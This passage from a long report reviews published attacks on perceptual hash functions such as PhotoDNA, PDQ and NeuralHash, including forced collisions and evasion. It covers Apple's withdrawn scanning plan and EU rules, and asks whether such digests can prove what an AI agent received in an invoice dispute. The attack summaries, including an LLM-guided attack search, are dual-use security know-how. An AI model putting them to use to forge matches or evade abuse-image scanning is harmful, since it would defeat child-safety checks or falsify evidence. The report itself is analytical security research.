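Deryck and colleagues produced exact collisions and exact second preimages, and they describe the resulting images as visually appealing. The images looked even better when the researchers accepted digests that were close but not identical. They expect further tuning to improve image quality, speed or both.

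Exact matches are a serious problem. Lowering the threshold removes most natural false matches, but two images with identical digests match even at a threshold of zero.

Deryck and colleagues attribute the attacks to PhotoDNA's design. The function is piecewise linear, so within certain ranges its output changes in proportion to changes in the pixel values. It is also differentiable, so anyone who knows the formula can calculate which small changes to an image would bring its digest closer to a target.

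PhotoDNA also uses only the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values. Pure red and pure blue have the same sum, so swapping the colours of a chart's red and blue lines would leave its digest unchanged, even though a reader would draw the opposite conclusion. PDQ gives the three colours different weights, so pure red has a brightness of 76 and pure blue has 29.

A third weakness is that it is trivial to find images whose PhotoDNA digest is all zeros. These images all collide, so an all-zero digest in a log would not identify a particular image. The same techniques can also recover the rough shapes in a picture from its digest, which is a privacy problem.

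The researchers reported their findings to Microsoft in October 2025. *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) quotes Microsoft's reply, which denied that the behaviour was a security vulnerability. Microsoft said that systems like PhotoDNA are "not intended to provide cryptographic security guarantees" and that malicious manipulation is a widely recognised limitation. In March 2026, the news site CyberInsider reported that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use. Both accounts can be true, since a company can accept that an attack works without regarding it as a flaw to fix urgently. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their separate discussions with Microsoft about natural collisions as constructive.

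Microsoft's position is defensible for a scanning service, which can still catch many people who don't know how to attack it. But it suits an input record poorly, because people consult that record when someone may be lying.

### Six years of earlier attacks

*Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traces research on forced matches, or collisions, back to a 2020 investigation by Brian Dolhansky and Cristian Canton Ferrer.

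Struppek and colleagues attacked NeuralHash in 2021 with white-box access, using 10,000 photos from ImageNet. To evade matching, they changed the digests of a large majority of the photos with barely visible edits. Changing a single pixel was sometimes enough. In the main test, an attack counted as successful if any of the digest's 96 bits changed. This makes sense if a system accepts only identical digests, as Apple's description of its own system suggests, but a system with a matching threshold would still recognise a copy that differed by one bit. They also showed that larger changes to the image could move the digest further. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, Struppek and colleagues also made second preimages with imperceptible changes. Other people had published forged NeuralHash collisions soon after the function became available.

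Bhatia and Meng then showed in 2022 that an attacker didn't need NeuralHash's internal parameters. They found that the whole function behaves almost linearly, despite its neural network, which allowed black-box attacks that evaded detection or produced near-collisions.

Other studies from these years focused on evasion. In 2021, Hao, Luo and colleagues published black-box attacks on image searches that use perceptual hashes, such as those in digital forensics and cybercrime research. The attacks move an image's hash further from the original's while changing the image's appearance as little as possible. In 2022, Shubham Jain and colleagues tested evasion on pHash, PDQ and two simpler functions. Madden and colleagues reported that their black-box attack on PDQ succeeded 73% of the time, with modest damage to the image but up to 8 million queries.

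In 2023 Jonathan Prokos and colleagues attacked PhotoDNA and PDQ, trying to force both missed matches and false matches. Madden and colleagues report that forcing missed matches on PhotoDNA worked 90% of the time and took about 30,000 queries. Forcing false matches worked for 83% of the PhotoDNA images after about 2 million queries and for all the PDQ images after about 600,000, but it severely damaged the PDQ images. Zhang and colleagues put the success rate for false matches on PhotoDNA higher, at 90%, and estimate that each one took about four hours on a graphics card.

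### Four functions on ordinary computers

Zhang and colleagues aimed to make such attacks more efficient and to use one approach for all four of the best-known functions. They had black-box access to pHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA and white-box access to NeuralHash. They tested evasion on 50 ImageNet photos and false matches on 50 pairs. To force a match, their attacker needed the target's digest but not the image, so keeping an image secret doesn't prevent the attack if its digest is known.

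The last two columns of the table show image damage measured by LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to people. Identical pictures score 0.

| Function | Matching threshold | Successful evasion | Successful false matches | Damage, evasion | Damage, false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 12 of 64 bits | 100% | 100% | 0.22–0.24 | 0.29–0.30 |
| PDQ | 92 of 256 bits | 100% | 100% | 0.45–0.49 | 0.42–0.46 |
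| PhotoDNA | L1 distance of 3,855 | 100% | 100% | 0.21–0.23 | 0.43–0.48 |
| NeuralHash | 17 of 96 bits | 100% | 92–98% | 0.19 | 0.27–0.33 |

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on PhotoDNA with a stricter L1 threshold of 1,800 to allow a direct comparison with Prokos and colleagues. Every attempt succeeded, in about half an hour on an ordinary six-core desktop processor, but the total pixel change, measured as an L2 distance, was more than twice as large as in the earlier study. A false match on PDQ took about four minutes and changed the image about as much as in the earlier study. Zhang and colleagues say they prioritized success and speed over image quality. When they let the PDQ attack run for about 45 minutes, the change fell from 0.42 to 0.29.

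The thresholds in the table are very loose. Zhang and colleagues compared 157 different photos with one another and set each function's threshold at the distance between the closest pair. This gave PDQ a threshold of 92 bits, while Meta recommends 31. If PDQ digests were random, about one unrelated image in 450,000 would fall below Zhang's threshold by chance. At Meta's threshold, this would practically never happen.

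A loose threshold makes false matches easier to force but evasion harder, because the altered copy has to move further from the original. Zhang's false matches on PDQ ended about 91 bits from their targets on average, so most would not have counted as matches under Meta's 31-bit rule. But the PDQ evasion results would have been at least as good under that rule, since an image that has moved 92 bits is well past 31.

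Zhang and colleagues also checked whether an altered image that no longer matched its original might match a different image on a list. This happened more often as the list grew towards 50,000 images, so a scanning service could catch some altered images by accident. That can't happen in the invoice dispute, because the investigator checks one file against one entry.

### A language model that improves the attacks

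The human effort needed to design an attack is also falling. Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, used a language model to guide a search for better programs to force false matches on pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash with black-box access. On 30 pairs of ImageNet photos, the resulting programs succeeded about as often as earlier black-box attacks, or more often, while needing substantially fewer queries and changing the images less.

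The researchers combined the success rate, the number of queries and the image damage into one score, for which lower is better. The search produced a program that scored 41.2% lower than the best starting program on NeuralHash, 38.3% lower on PDQ and 34.0% lower on pHash, but only 8.1% lower on PhotoDNA. Some or all of each reduction could come from fewer queries or less damage rather than more successes. With only 30 pairs, small differences between functions could be due to chance.

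Knowing PhotoDNA's formula can help an attacker a great deal. The black-box search improved least on this function, while Deryck and colleagues, who knew the formula, succeeded almost every time using a laptop.

A master's thesis finished in spring 2026 ran the same tests on six perceptual hash configurations with the same 500 photos, which makes them easier to compare. The six were PDQ, NeuralHash, pHash with 64-bit and 256-bit digests, and two versions of a function called SmartHash. The attacker either had white-box access or used a simplified stand-in for the function that made the calculations possible. Evasion worked for every photo on all six configurations at thresholds meant to reflect practical use, and the altered photos remained structurally very similar to the originals.

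Success rates for false matches varied more. With 64-bit pHash, an exact collision succeeded for 42.2% of the photos, but a near-collision, differing in at most a tenth of the bits, succeeded for 99.4%. This gap is to be expected, since about 83 million digests lie within 6 bits of any 64-bit digest and only one matches it exactly. NeuralHash was also highly vulnerable to near-collisions at this threshold. PDQ, 256-bit pHash and SmartHash did better against the methods tested, although another method might succeed.

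### The case for robustness

Madden and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2024. They argued that earlier researchers had given attackers too much freedom, and that almost any black-box attack will succeed if it can damage the image enough and make enough queries. They therefore tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash under limits they considered realistic.

They used 100 ImageNet photos and allowed at most 5,000 queries for each. They kept the average change per pixel below 0.1, or roughly a tenth of the range from black to white. They counted a false match only if fewer than a tenth of the digest's bits differed from the target, and an evasion only if at least three tenths changed.

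The table gives the best result from any method tested. The last column shows results with a defence that randomly flips a tenth of the bits in each digest.

| Function | Successful false matches | Successful evasion | Evasion with random bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 0% | 92% | 27% |
| PDQ | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| NeuralHash | 0% | 28% | 2% |

None of the attempts to force a match succeeded, and PDQ resisted evasion almost perfectly. Madden and colleagues attribute part of this to small, irregular changes in the digests. A black-box attacker learns by changing the image slightly and observing the digest, so bits that flip for no clear reason mislead the attacker. Their defence exaggerates this effect.

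The paper's conclusion that all three functions are notably robust is hard to reconcile with the 92% for PhotoDNA. The 92% came from one of the two-step attacks that Madden and colleagues designed, and that attack needed far fewer queries than the one by Prokos and colleagues.

The defence would also cause problems for an input record. Flipping a tenth of PDQ's 256 bits in the log would put the logged digest about 26 bits from that of a genuine copy, close to Meta's limit of 31. If the software flipped bits again when it computed the copy's digest, two digests of the same file would differ by about 46 bits on average, and an honest supplier would fail the check.

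### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. For a false match on PDQ, Madden and colleagues required a distance of at most 25 bits, while Zhang and colleagues accepted 91. Meta recommends a limit of 31, much closer to Madden's, so Madden and colleagues are right that the earlier results overstate the danger of false matches on PDQ at that setting.

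For evasion, however, the stricter definition makes PDQ look safer than it would be in practice. Madden and colleagues required a change of at least 77 bits, but 32 would be enough to escape Meta's threshold, so some attempts they counted as failures may have changed enough bits to escape it.

Madden and colleagues compared PhotoDNA digests by counting differing bits, while other researchers usually measure L1 or L2 distance, which can give a very different answer. In ordinary binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so an increase of one flips all eight bits. If every number in a digest went from 127 to 128, all 1,152 bits would change, but the L1 distance would be only 144, far below the usual threshold of 1,800. Counting bits can make PhotoDNA look easier to evade, and harder to force into a match, than L1 or L2 distance would.

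Image damage explains another part of the difference. Madden's test allowed a distortion of at most 0.1. On the same scale, the false matches that Prokos and colleagues forced had a distortion of 0.19 for PhotoDNA and 0.42 for PDQ. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with the Prokos study implies that their own images were damaged at least as much for PhotoDNA and about as much for PDQ, so those images would have failed Madden's test too. Zhang and colleagues point out that their altered images kept the visual content of the originals, but this is a lower standard than looking untouched, because a viewer can recognise a dog in a visibly damaged photo.

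The damage matters only if a person looks at the image, because software that compares digests won't detect it. In a dispute over $6,000, somebody will probably open the file, and an invoice covered in strange patterns would look suspicious. Madden's limit is therefore reasonable for this case, perhaps even generous, since an average change of a tenth of the full range can be easy to see on white paper.

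Madden and colleagues' limit on queries is harder to defend. Jain and colleagues' evasion attack on PDQ had a distortion of about 0.1, roughly Madden's limit, and used the same requirement that three tenths of the hash bits change. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 1% for Madden's attacks. The most obvious difference is that Jain allowed up to 8 million queries, 1,600 times as many as Madden.

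Madden and colleagues chose their query cap partly for practical reasons, because their programs for computing digests were slow and couldn't run in parallel. An attacker may not have these constraints. At two milliseconds per digest, the speed that Microsoft and its partners required of PhotoDNA in 2008, 5,000 queries would take ten seconds and 8 million would take about four and a half hours. A cap makes sense when a company computes digests only on its own servers and can refuse further requests, but it makes little sense when the attacker has a copy of the function.

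Attackers can get white-box access to PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash. PDQ is open source, a version of PhotoDNA has leaked, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted NeuralHash again from a later iPhone. Madden and colleagues ran black-box tests because Microsoft keeps PhotoDNA confidential and Apple has updated NeuralHash since researchers first extracted it, although the leaked PhotoDNA was already available. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which tests a method of protecting eight perceptual hashes against evasion, assumes a stronger, white-box attacker who knows the function, the matching rule, the threshold and the defence.

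Madden and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported a forced match within a tenth of the bits, and they concluded that all three functions resisted black-box attacks of this kind. In 2026, Deryck and colleagues produced matches on PhotoDNA at a distance of zero, and the thesis reported high success within a tenth of the bits for NeuralHash and 64-bit pHash. These attackers knew more than Madden's did, so the earlier measurements may still be correct, but they no longer describe the attacker that a PhotoDNA user should expect.

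The evidence that an attacker can reliably force false matches at a strict threshold is much weaker for PDQ than for PhotoDNA. PDQ resisted near-collisions better than NeuralHash in the thesis, and Zhang's high success rate depended on a threshold three times as loose as Meta's. False matches are still possible, since Preneel's June slides include carefully crafted ones for PDQ. Attackers with enough knowledge or enough queries have, however, evaded PDQ in most cases.

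Krylov's results weaken Madden's case in a different way, because they come from black-box attacks and reduce both of the quantities that Madden and colleagues wanted to limit. A more efficient attack can still need more than 5,000 queries, but a fixed limit offers less protection each time attacks improve.

### Consequences for the invoice dispute

None of these studies attacked an agent's input record, and no published test appears to have done so. Most of the researchers had scanning services in mind, and Hao and colleagues studied image search. Most of the tests used photographs, so success rates may differ for documents. Alterations are harder to hide on blank paper than in grass or hair, but functions that shrink a page to a tiny grid discard most of what is written on it.

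None of these attacks works on cryptographic hashes, so the exact-file claim is unaffected if the log contains a SHA-256 digest. A perceptual digest alone doesn't support the claim. Deryck and colleagues can give two different images the same PhotoDNA digest, so even a distance of zero wouldn't show that the supplier's file is the one that arrived, and neither would equal NeuralHash or pHash digests.

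These attacks weaken the look-alike claim most. A match is strong evidence that an image isn't an unrelated picture only if nobody has tampered with the image, so the claim fails when the person who produces it would profit from a match and knows how to force one. The insurer in the example would need to find a second preimage. That is infeasible for SHA-256, but Deryck and colleagues almost always succeeded against PhotoDNA.

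A forger who wants to change only the amount on an invoice may not need an attack, because PDQ and PhotoDNA would probably match the two versions anyway. The attacks also make matches possible between images that look quite different, such as invoices from two different suppliers.

Zhang's false matches are less threatening here because anyone who looked at the page would probably notice the damage. They would be more dangerous in an automated check that compares digests without anyone seeing the image. Deryck's false matches are more worrying in both settings because the researchers report much better image quality.

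A failed match is also weak evidence that two images differ when the person who made the copy would benefit from a mismatch, as a supplier who bills twice for the same work would. Zhang and colleagues and the thesis both report successful evasion on every image tested, and Deryck and colleagues report a success rate close to that. A failed match is still fairly strong evidence against a copy that has only been through ordinary recompression.

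Madden's results offer the look-alike claim some protection, but only if nobody can make many queries. This limit is hard to enforce because the supplier has to compute the digest of its own file to check the record. If it can do this on its own computer, it can do it millions of times. A neutral service could compute digests for both sides and limit requests. Both sides would have to trust the service, which would need to tighten the limit as black-box attacks improved. It would also have to use a function that nobody could copy, which rules out PDQ and probably PhotoDNA and NeuralHash.

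These attacks further weaken perceptual hashes as evidence of what a model received. The researchers measured how much the digests and pictures changed, but not what an AI model read in the altered pictures. Even if the operator logged a perceptual digest of the prepared pixels, a match without tampering would show only that an image with a similar layout had reached the model, not which amount was on it. If either side could have altered the image it now presents, a PhotoDNA match wouldn't establish even the layout.

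## What went wrong in systems that scan for illegal images

Companies that scan for images of child sexual abuse combine perceptual hashes with other protections. They keep the function or the list of digests secret, and they usually have people check at least some of the matches. Apple also planned to wait for several matches before acting. An agent's input record could use the same hash functions, but it would lack most of these protections.

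### Apple's design

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known abuse images while uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage. This is a form of client-side scanning, in which the user's device checks content against a list of fingerprints. Apple (2021) explained the safeguards in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*.

Child-safety organisations would supply NeuralHash digests of known abuse images. Apple would keep only the digests that at least two organisations under different governments had submitted, then encrypt the list and ship it inside the operating system. For each upload, the phone would compute the photo's digest, compare it with the list and put the result in an encrypted "safety voucher" with a low-resolution copy of the photo. The encryption would prevent the phone from determining whether the photo matched.

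Apple's servers could open vouchers only for matching photos, and only after an account passed a threshold of about 30 matches. A second perceptual hash on the servers would check the low-resolution copies, in case someone had altered harmless photos to make them match. A person would then look at the copies. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC.

The threshold of 30 came from a calculation. Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's digests and found three false matches, or one in 33 million. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, and it wanted the chance of wrongly flagging an account to stay below one in a trillion. If an account holds *N* photos, each falsely matches with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least *t* false matches is close to

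Σ e^(−*Np*) (*Np*)^*k* / *k*!, summed over all *k* ≥ *t*.

At Apple's assumed rate, an account with a million photos would have one false match on average (*Np* = 1), and the chance of it reaching 30 is about 10^−33. The account would need about 5.7 million photos for that chance to reach one in a trillion.

However, errors within one person's library may not be independent. People take bursts of nearly identical pictures, and if one falsely matches, the others may too. In an extreme case, a library of a million photos might consist entirely of bursts of ten that always matched or failed together. If each burst had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the library would have about a one in 6,500 chance of at least three such bursts, enough to reach 30 matches. The second hash and the human reviewers would then have to catch the mistake.

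In the June 2026 slides, Preneel gives a much more alarming estimate, assuming that each EU citizen takes 597 selfies a year and that abuse databases contain 17.5 to 19 million images. The system would wrongly report 69,000 people in the first year if ten NeuralHash matches triggered a report, and 39 million if five did. These figures imply a false match for about one selfie in 250. At that rate, hardly anyone would reach Apple's threshold of 30 matches in a year, but matches accumulate, and more than one person in ten would reach it within ten years.

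Apple's tests suggest a far lower rate. Apple also compared about 500,000 images of adult pornography with NCMEC's digests and found no false matches, while Preneel's rate would predict about 2,000. The list's size alone could explain this result only if the list were hundreds of times smaller. The difference more likely arises because Preneel's estimate relies on tests with celebrity portraits, which resemble one another more than most photos do. Apple's result is better evidence about the real list, but outsiders can't repeat the test without access to that list.

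### Extraction, collisions and withdrawal

Apple's operating systems already contained NeuralHash, and within weeks Asuhariet Ygvar (apparently a pseudonym) had extracted it. According to Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, Cory Cornelius then used the extracted function to make two different images with the same digest.

Apple replied that this was not the version it planned to use for scanning, as MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports. It also pointed to the second hash on its servers, which it would keep secret. Apple had published its plan for this check about a week earlier, so the check was not a response to the collision.

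Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. Another researcher, Nicholas Weaver, thought forged matches would only annoy Apple's reviewers until they found a way to filter them out. Both were probably right. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel later found natural collisions in a version from an iPhone running iOS 16.2, but a reviewer who saw a harmless picture would have had no reason to report anyone.

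To frame someone, an attacker would also have needed a digest from Apple's list. The list was encrypted, but Educated Guesswork points out that anyone with one of the listed images could compute its digest with the extracted function. The second hash would help only if images that collide under NeuralHash were unlikely to collide under the second hash too. Apple published no figures on how likely that was.

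Apple had no obvious defence against evasion. It could have tried to hide the hash function, but this would have conflicted with its promise that security researchers could inspect the matching code on their own devices. Apple also seems to have assumed that few people would try to evade the system, since anyone could avoid scanning by turning off iCloud Photos.

Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and abandoned the plan in December 2022. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel attribute the withdrawal to strong criticism over privacy and security, so the collisions were at most part of the reason. Critics warned, for example, that governments could extend such a system to political dissent or use it to identify whistleblowers.

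NeuralHash remains on Apple's devices, and Apple hasn't disclosed its current purpose. After reproducing Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's findings on natural collisions, Apple acknowledged the issues and said it was investigating solutions. Apple's web page *Expanded Protections for Children* now describes a feature that warns children about nudity in pictures, which it analyses on the device. The page doesn't mention scanning for known abuse images.

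### PhotoDNA's leaked code

Microsoft, by contrast, relied on secrecy to protect PhotoDNA. But several leaks gave outsiders working code, which let them compute as many digests as they liked even though they couldn't see how the function worked. In March 2026, Deryck and colleagues published a mathematical description of the function, which removed most of the remaining secrecy.

Replacing a hash function is hard because someone would have to hash all the original images again to rebuild every list, and few organisations may legally hold those images. According to Apple, NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States legally allowed to hold them. An operator whose log contains only digests couldn't move its old entries to a new function at all, because it wouldn't have the originals.

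Microsoft had called the attacks a known limitation of the technology. But Preneel notes that on 26 April 2026, more than six weeks after the paper appeared, Microsoft's website still described PhotoDNA digests as impossible to reverse. The European Commission makes a similar claim about hashing in general. Deryck and colleagues recovered only the rough shapes of pictures, but that is enough to show that calling the digests impossible to reverse is too strong.

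Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel confirm that their results on natural collisions apply to the current version of PhotoDNA. They report that work continues on reducing its false positives and improving appeals.

### What the error figures measure

Until April 2026, EU law required providers that voluntarily scanned private messages to publish yearly reports with their error rates. The European Commission collected the figures for 2023 and 2024 in its November 2025 report, but they are hard to compare because each provider chose its own definition of an error rate.

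| Provider | 2023 | 2024 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that human reviewers rejected |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after appeals, as a share of items Meta acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Automatic flags on which moderators took no action |

Google's figure comes closest to an error rate for hash matching because it is based on what reviewers saw rather than on user complaints. But it covers fewer than 2,000 matches a year.

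Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) calls its 0.12% an "overturn rate", which is more accurate than "false-positive rate". Users appealed about 76,900 of the 1.5 million items in 2024, or 5%, and Meta restored 2.3% of those, or about 1,800. If the other 95% contained errors at the same rate, about 35,000 items would have been wrong in total. That is probably too high, since wrongly accused users have more reason to appeal, but it shows how much the figure depends on who appeals. Meta also doesn't specify which hash functions it used, so 0.12% isn't an error rate for PhotoDNA or PDQ.

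People at Meta audit a daily sample of the matches. The results of those audits would be better evidence than appeals, but Meta's report doesn't include them.

Microsoft uses PhotoDNA and MD5 to scan for abuse images. It reports that in 2024 it checked more than 9.6 billion items worldwide, identified over 26,000 as abuse images and reversed decisions on 22. A European Commission table covering both 2023 and 2024 lists 34 reversals for Microsoft. The Commission adds that Microsoft considered its data insufficient to calculate an error rate.

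The 22 reversals amount to one for every 436 million items checked. If PhotoDNA wrongly flagged one image in 50 billion, the figure usually quoted for it, Microsoft should have seen about 0.2 errors in 9.6 billion checks. The gap doesn't disprove that figure, because some reversals may have involved images that matched correctly but should never have been on the list. There may also have been mistakes that nobody noticed. Microsoft's analysts check the images behind digests from other organisations, which should reduce errors in the list but can't stop unrelated images from matching.

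### Hash errors and classifier errors

Some people have lost accounts or faced police investigations because of false flags, but not all of those flags came from hash matching. Many services also use classifiers, programs that can flag new pictures based on patterns learned from examples. Hash matching flags only pictures that resemble one on a list, so the two methods make different mistakes.

In 2022, The New York Times reported on a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. Google flagged the photos as abuse, closed his accounts and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his accounts. The photos were new, so they couldn't have been on any list of known images. Google's classifier flagged them, and human review didn't prevent the report.

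Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also mention documented cases of people who suffered severe consequences after being wrongly flagged, but don't specify whether a hash or a classifier made the mistake. These cases are evidence that scanning can harm innocent people, but they count against perceptual hashes only if a hash match caused the harm.

Yubo's high error rates come from detecting new abuse images and grooming, in which adults approach children online to abuse them. Its 2024 error rate of 13% is 24 times Google's rate for hash matching, although the two rates are defined slightly differently.

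Classifier figures are also easy to misread. The European Commission cites a classifier made by the non-profit Thorn, which users can set to 99% precision, and equates this with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But precision is the share of flags that are correct, so at 99% precision one flag in a hundred is wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. At a rate of 0.1%, checking Microsoft's 9.6 billion items would produce about 9.6 million false flags, or roughly 370 for every abuse image that Microsoft identified.

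### The case for scanning

Defenders of hash matching point to how much it finds. The 1.5 million items Meta found in 2024 came only from private message threads that included an EU user and weren't end-to-end encrypted, meaning that people other than the participants could read them. The European Commission concludes that voluntary reporting helped identify thousands of children and remove millions of images and videos from circulation.

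Catherine De Bolle, head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern when the EU rules that allowed this scanning were about to expire in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, considers matching known images effective and compatible with privacy. Steinebach, who studied PhotoDNA's weaknesses, still calls it an important tool.

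There is strong evidence that scanning finds illegal material, but weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. The European Commission couldn't establish a clear link between providers' reports and convictions. It also found too little data to say definitively whether the scanning was proportionate, though it saw no signs that the scanning was disproportionate.

Human reviewers catch false matches, and Google's rejected ten in 2024, but companies don't always wait for review before they act. Meta describes audits of daily samples, alerts for large clusters of matches, and appeals, which suggests it removes many items before a person has looked at them. Apple's plan was stricter, since a reviewer had to confirm the images before the company closed an account or reported anyone.

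Scanning can therefore be useful even when the hash function makes mistakes, because a service can correct a false match by looking at the picture, and it can miss many images and still find others. Neither advantage helps much in a dispute over one invoice whose original has expired.

### EU and UK rules in late 2026

EU law currently allows hash matching on private messages but doesn't require it. The rules that let providers scan messages despite EU privacy law lapsed on 3 April 2026. Lawmakers restored them in July with Regulation 2026/1881, which is valid until 3 April 2028.

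According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 2nd reading* (2026), members voted 314 to 276 on 9 July to reject the proposed renewal, but the rejection failed because it required an absolute majority of all members at that stage. Parliament then voted to exclude communications that use end-to-end encryption, and the final regulation excludes them.

Talks on a permanent law continue, with the next round due on 8 December. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators have provisionally left encrypted messages out of the law. If that holds, client-side scanning like Apple's should fall outside it too. At least nine member states want providers to be able to look for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, with approval in advance.

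In the UK, Ofcom regulates such services under the Online Safety Act 2023. Its codes of practice, which took effect in March 2025, recommend that many large or high-risk services use hash matching to detect known abuse images, but only in content that users share publicly. The Act also lets Ofcom order a service to use approved technology on private messages, if the technology meets minimum accuracy standards.

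The EU rules would be of little help to a court in the invoice dispute. The 2021 regulation required technology to be "sufficiently reliable" and to limit errors as far as possible, but the Commission's summary of these duties gives no maximum error rate. Even if it did, a rate acceptable for finding images to review might be far too high for settling a dispute without the original.

### Which safeguards an input record would have

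The table compares the main safeguards in scanning systems with what an agent's log could offer.

| Safeguard | In scanning systems | In an agent's input record |
|---|---|---|
| Secret function | PhotoDNA, until its code leaked | Unsuitable if the other side must check the digest |
| Secret list of digests | Common | Little help against someone who has the file or the digest |
| Several matches | About 30 in Apple's plan | Usually one file and one entry |
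| Second hash | Part of Apple's plan | Easy to add, but hard to keep secret |
| Human review | Common, though not always before action | Useful mainly if someone kept the original |

Secrecy helps little because the parties to a dispute need access. The supplier has to check its own file, and as part of the claim the insurer may receive the logged digest, which is all that Zhang and colleagues' attack needed.

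Requiring several matches protects mainly against accidental ones. If a dispute concerned 30 invoices, 30 unrelated images would almost never all match by chance. But a forger who succeeds with 99% of images would have a 74% chance of succeeding with all 30 at the first attempt, and could try again with any that failed. Requiring all 30 to match would also hurt an honest supplier, because one badly cropped copy could make the whole set fail.

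A second hash is the easiest safeguard to borrow from scanning systems. Storing both a PDQ digest and a PhotoDNA digest would take only 176 bytes, but the operator would have to disclose both functions, so a forger could try to match both at once. Both functions would also probably overlook the changed digit, so a match on both would be weak evidence of the amount the image showed.

One of Apple's less prominent safeguards would be more useful. Apple required two organisations under different governments to submit the same digest, which limited what either could secretly add to the list. Similarly, the supplier and the company could each record the invoice's digest when the supplier sends it. If only one of them later changed its record, the mismatch would be visible.

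Human review would lose most of its value in the invoice dispute. Apple's reviewers couldn't compare a flagged photo with the original, because Apple didn't possess the images on its list. But they only had to decide whether the photo showed abuse, and a forged match would usually be visibly harmless. There, a reviewer would see two ordinary invoices, one for $1,200 and one for $7,200, with nothing in either to show which one the agent received.

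The reviewer would need the original or a readable copy to settle that. Even Apple's safety vouchers included a low-resolution copy of each photo. A log could also include a low-resolution copy, but the copy would help only if the disputed digit stayed legible.

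## Perceptual hashes with mathematical guarantees

A hash can tolerate small changes and still resist an attacker who knows exactly how it works, as long as "small" is defined by something a computer can measure, such as the number of bits that differ. Cryptographers have proved this for several constructions since 2019, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to solve. The proofs don't cover similarity as people see it, which PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash are designed to capture.

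### Comparing inputs through their digests

Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions*, set out the definition. A property-preserving hash comes with a second algorithm, Eval, which takes two digests and reports whether the original inputs have some property *P*, such as differing in at most *t* bits. Someone picks the function *h* at random from a large family and publishes it. The hash is robust if no attacker with realistic computing power, knowing *h*, has more than a negligible chance of finding inputs *x* and *y* for which

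Eval(*h*(*x*), *h*(*y*)) ≠ *P*(*x*, *y*).

Ordinary cryptographic hashes already meet this standard for one property, equality, because a wrong answer would be a collision. Closeness is harder because the hash must guarantee both that close inputs match and that distant ones don't. Boyle and colleagues give the example of face recognition. Earlier methods guaranteed that a person whose face had changed slightly would still match, but they didn't rule out someone else passing as that person by slightly altering their own face.

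One construction takes many small, overlapping selections of the input's bits and hashes each with a collision-resistant function such as SHA-256. Two inputs that differ in only a few bits have mostly identical selections, so most of their digests match. When many bits differ, most of the selections do too, and an attacker could hide this only by finding collisions. The method is reliable for inputs that are clearly close or clearly far apart, but may give either answer for inputs in between.

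Some properties allow no useful compression. Boyle and colleagues proved that a digest must be *n* bits long to show which of two *n*-bit numbers is larger, so a log that had to support checks against any spending limit could record the amount itself without using more space. They also cite an earlier proof that no linear function can be robust for a common measure of distance. The proof doesn't strictly apply to NeuralHash or PhotoDNA, which are only approximately or piecewise linear, but it suggests that their weaknesses are hard to fix with small adjustments.

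### A seven-bit example

*Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* (2021) removed the uncertain zone when comparing inputs by the number of bits that differ. *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing*, by Holmgren, Liu and colleagues, later gave a simpler method with shorter digests. The first part of the digest comes from an error-correcting code, a technique for repairing damaged messages, and the second part checks the result.

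A toy version can check whether two seven-bit strings differ in at most one place. It numbers the positions from 1 to 7, writes the positions of the 1s in binary, and combines them with XOR, which is binary addition without carrying.

| String | Bits | Positions of the 1s | First part of the digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1011001 | 1, 3, 4, 7 | 001 |
| *y* | 1011101 | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 100 |
| *z* | 0010001 | 3, 7 | 100 |

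Combining the first parts for *x* and *y* gives 101, which is 5 in binary, and those two strings differ only in position 5. But *x* and *z* also give 5, although they differ in positions 1 and 4, so the first part provides only a candidate answer.

The second part comes from a cryptographic hash that lets anyone compute the digest of the difference between two inputs from their digests. Eval uses it to check whether the difference really is a single 1 in position 5. The check succeeds for *y*, and it fails for *z* unless an attacker has found a collision.

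SHA-256 doesn't have this feature. Holmgren and colleagues instead use functions that rely on discrete logarithms or lattice problems. These functions need slightly different arithmetic, which makes the first part up to 1.6 times as long. Elliptic-curve signatures also rely on discrete logarithms, so the lattice version looks safer since December's announcement. A third version works with any collision-resistant hash, but its digest is longer.

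In this method, Eval also computes which bits differ, so anyone with the digest and a close enough copy could reconstruct the exact original. That could be very useful in a dispute, but it also means the digest doesn't hide the original from someone with a close copy.

### How long the digests have to be

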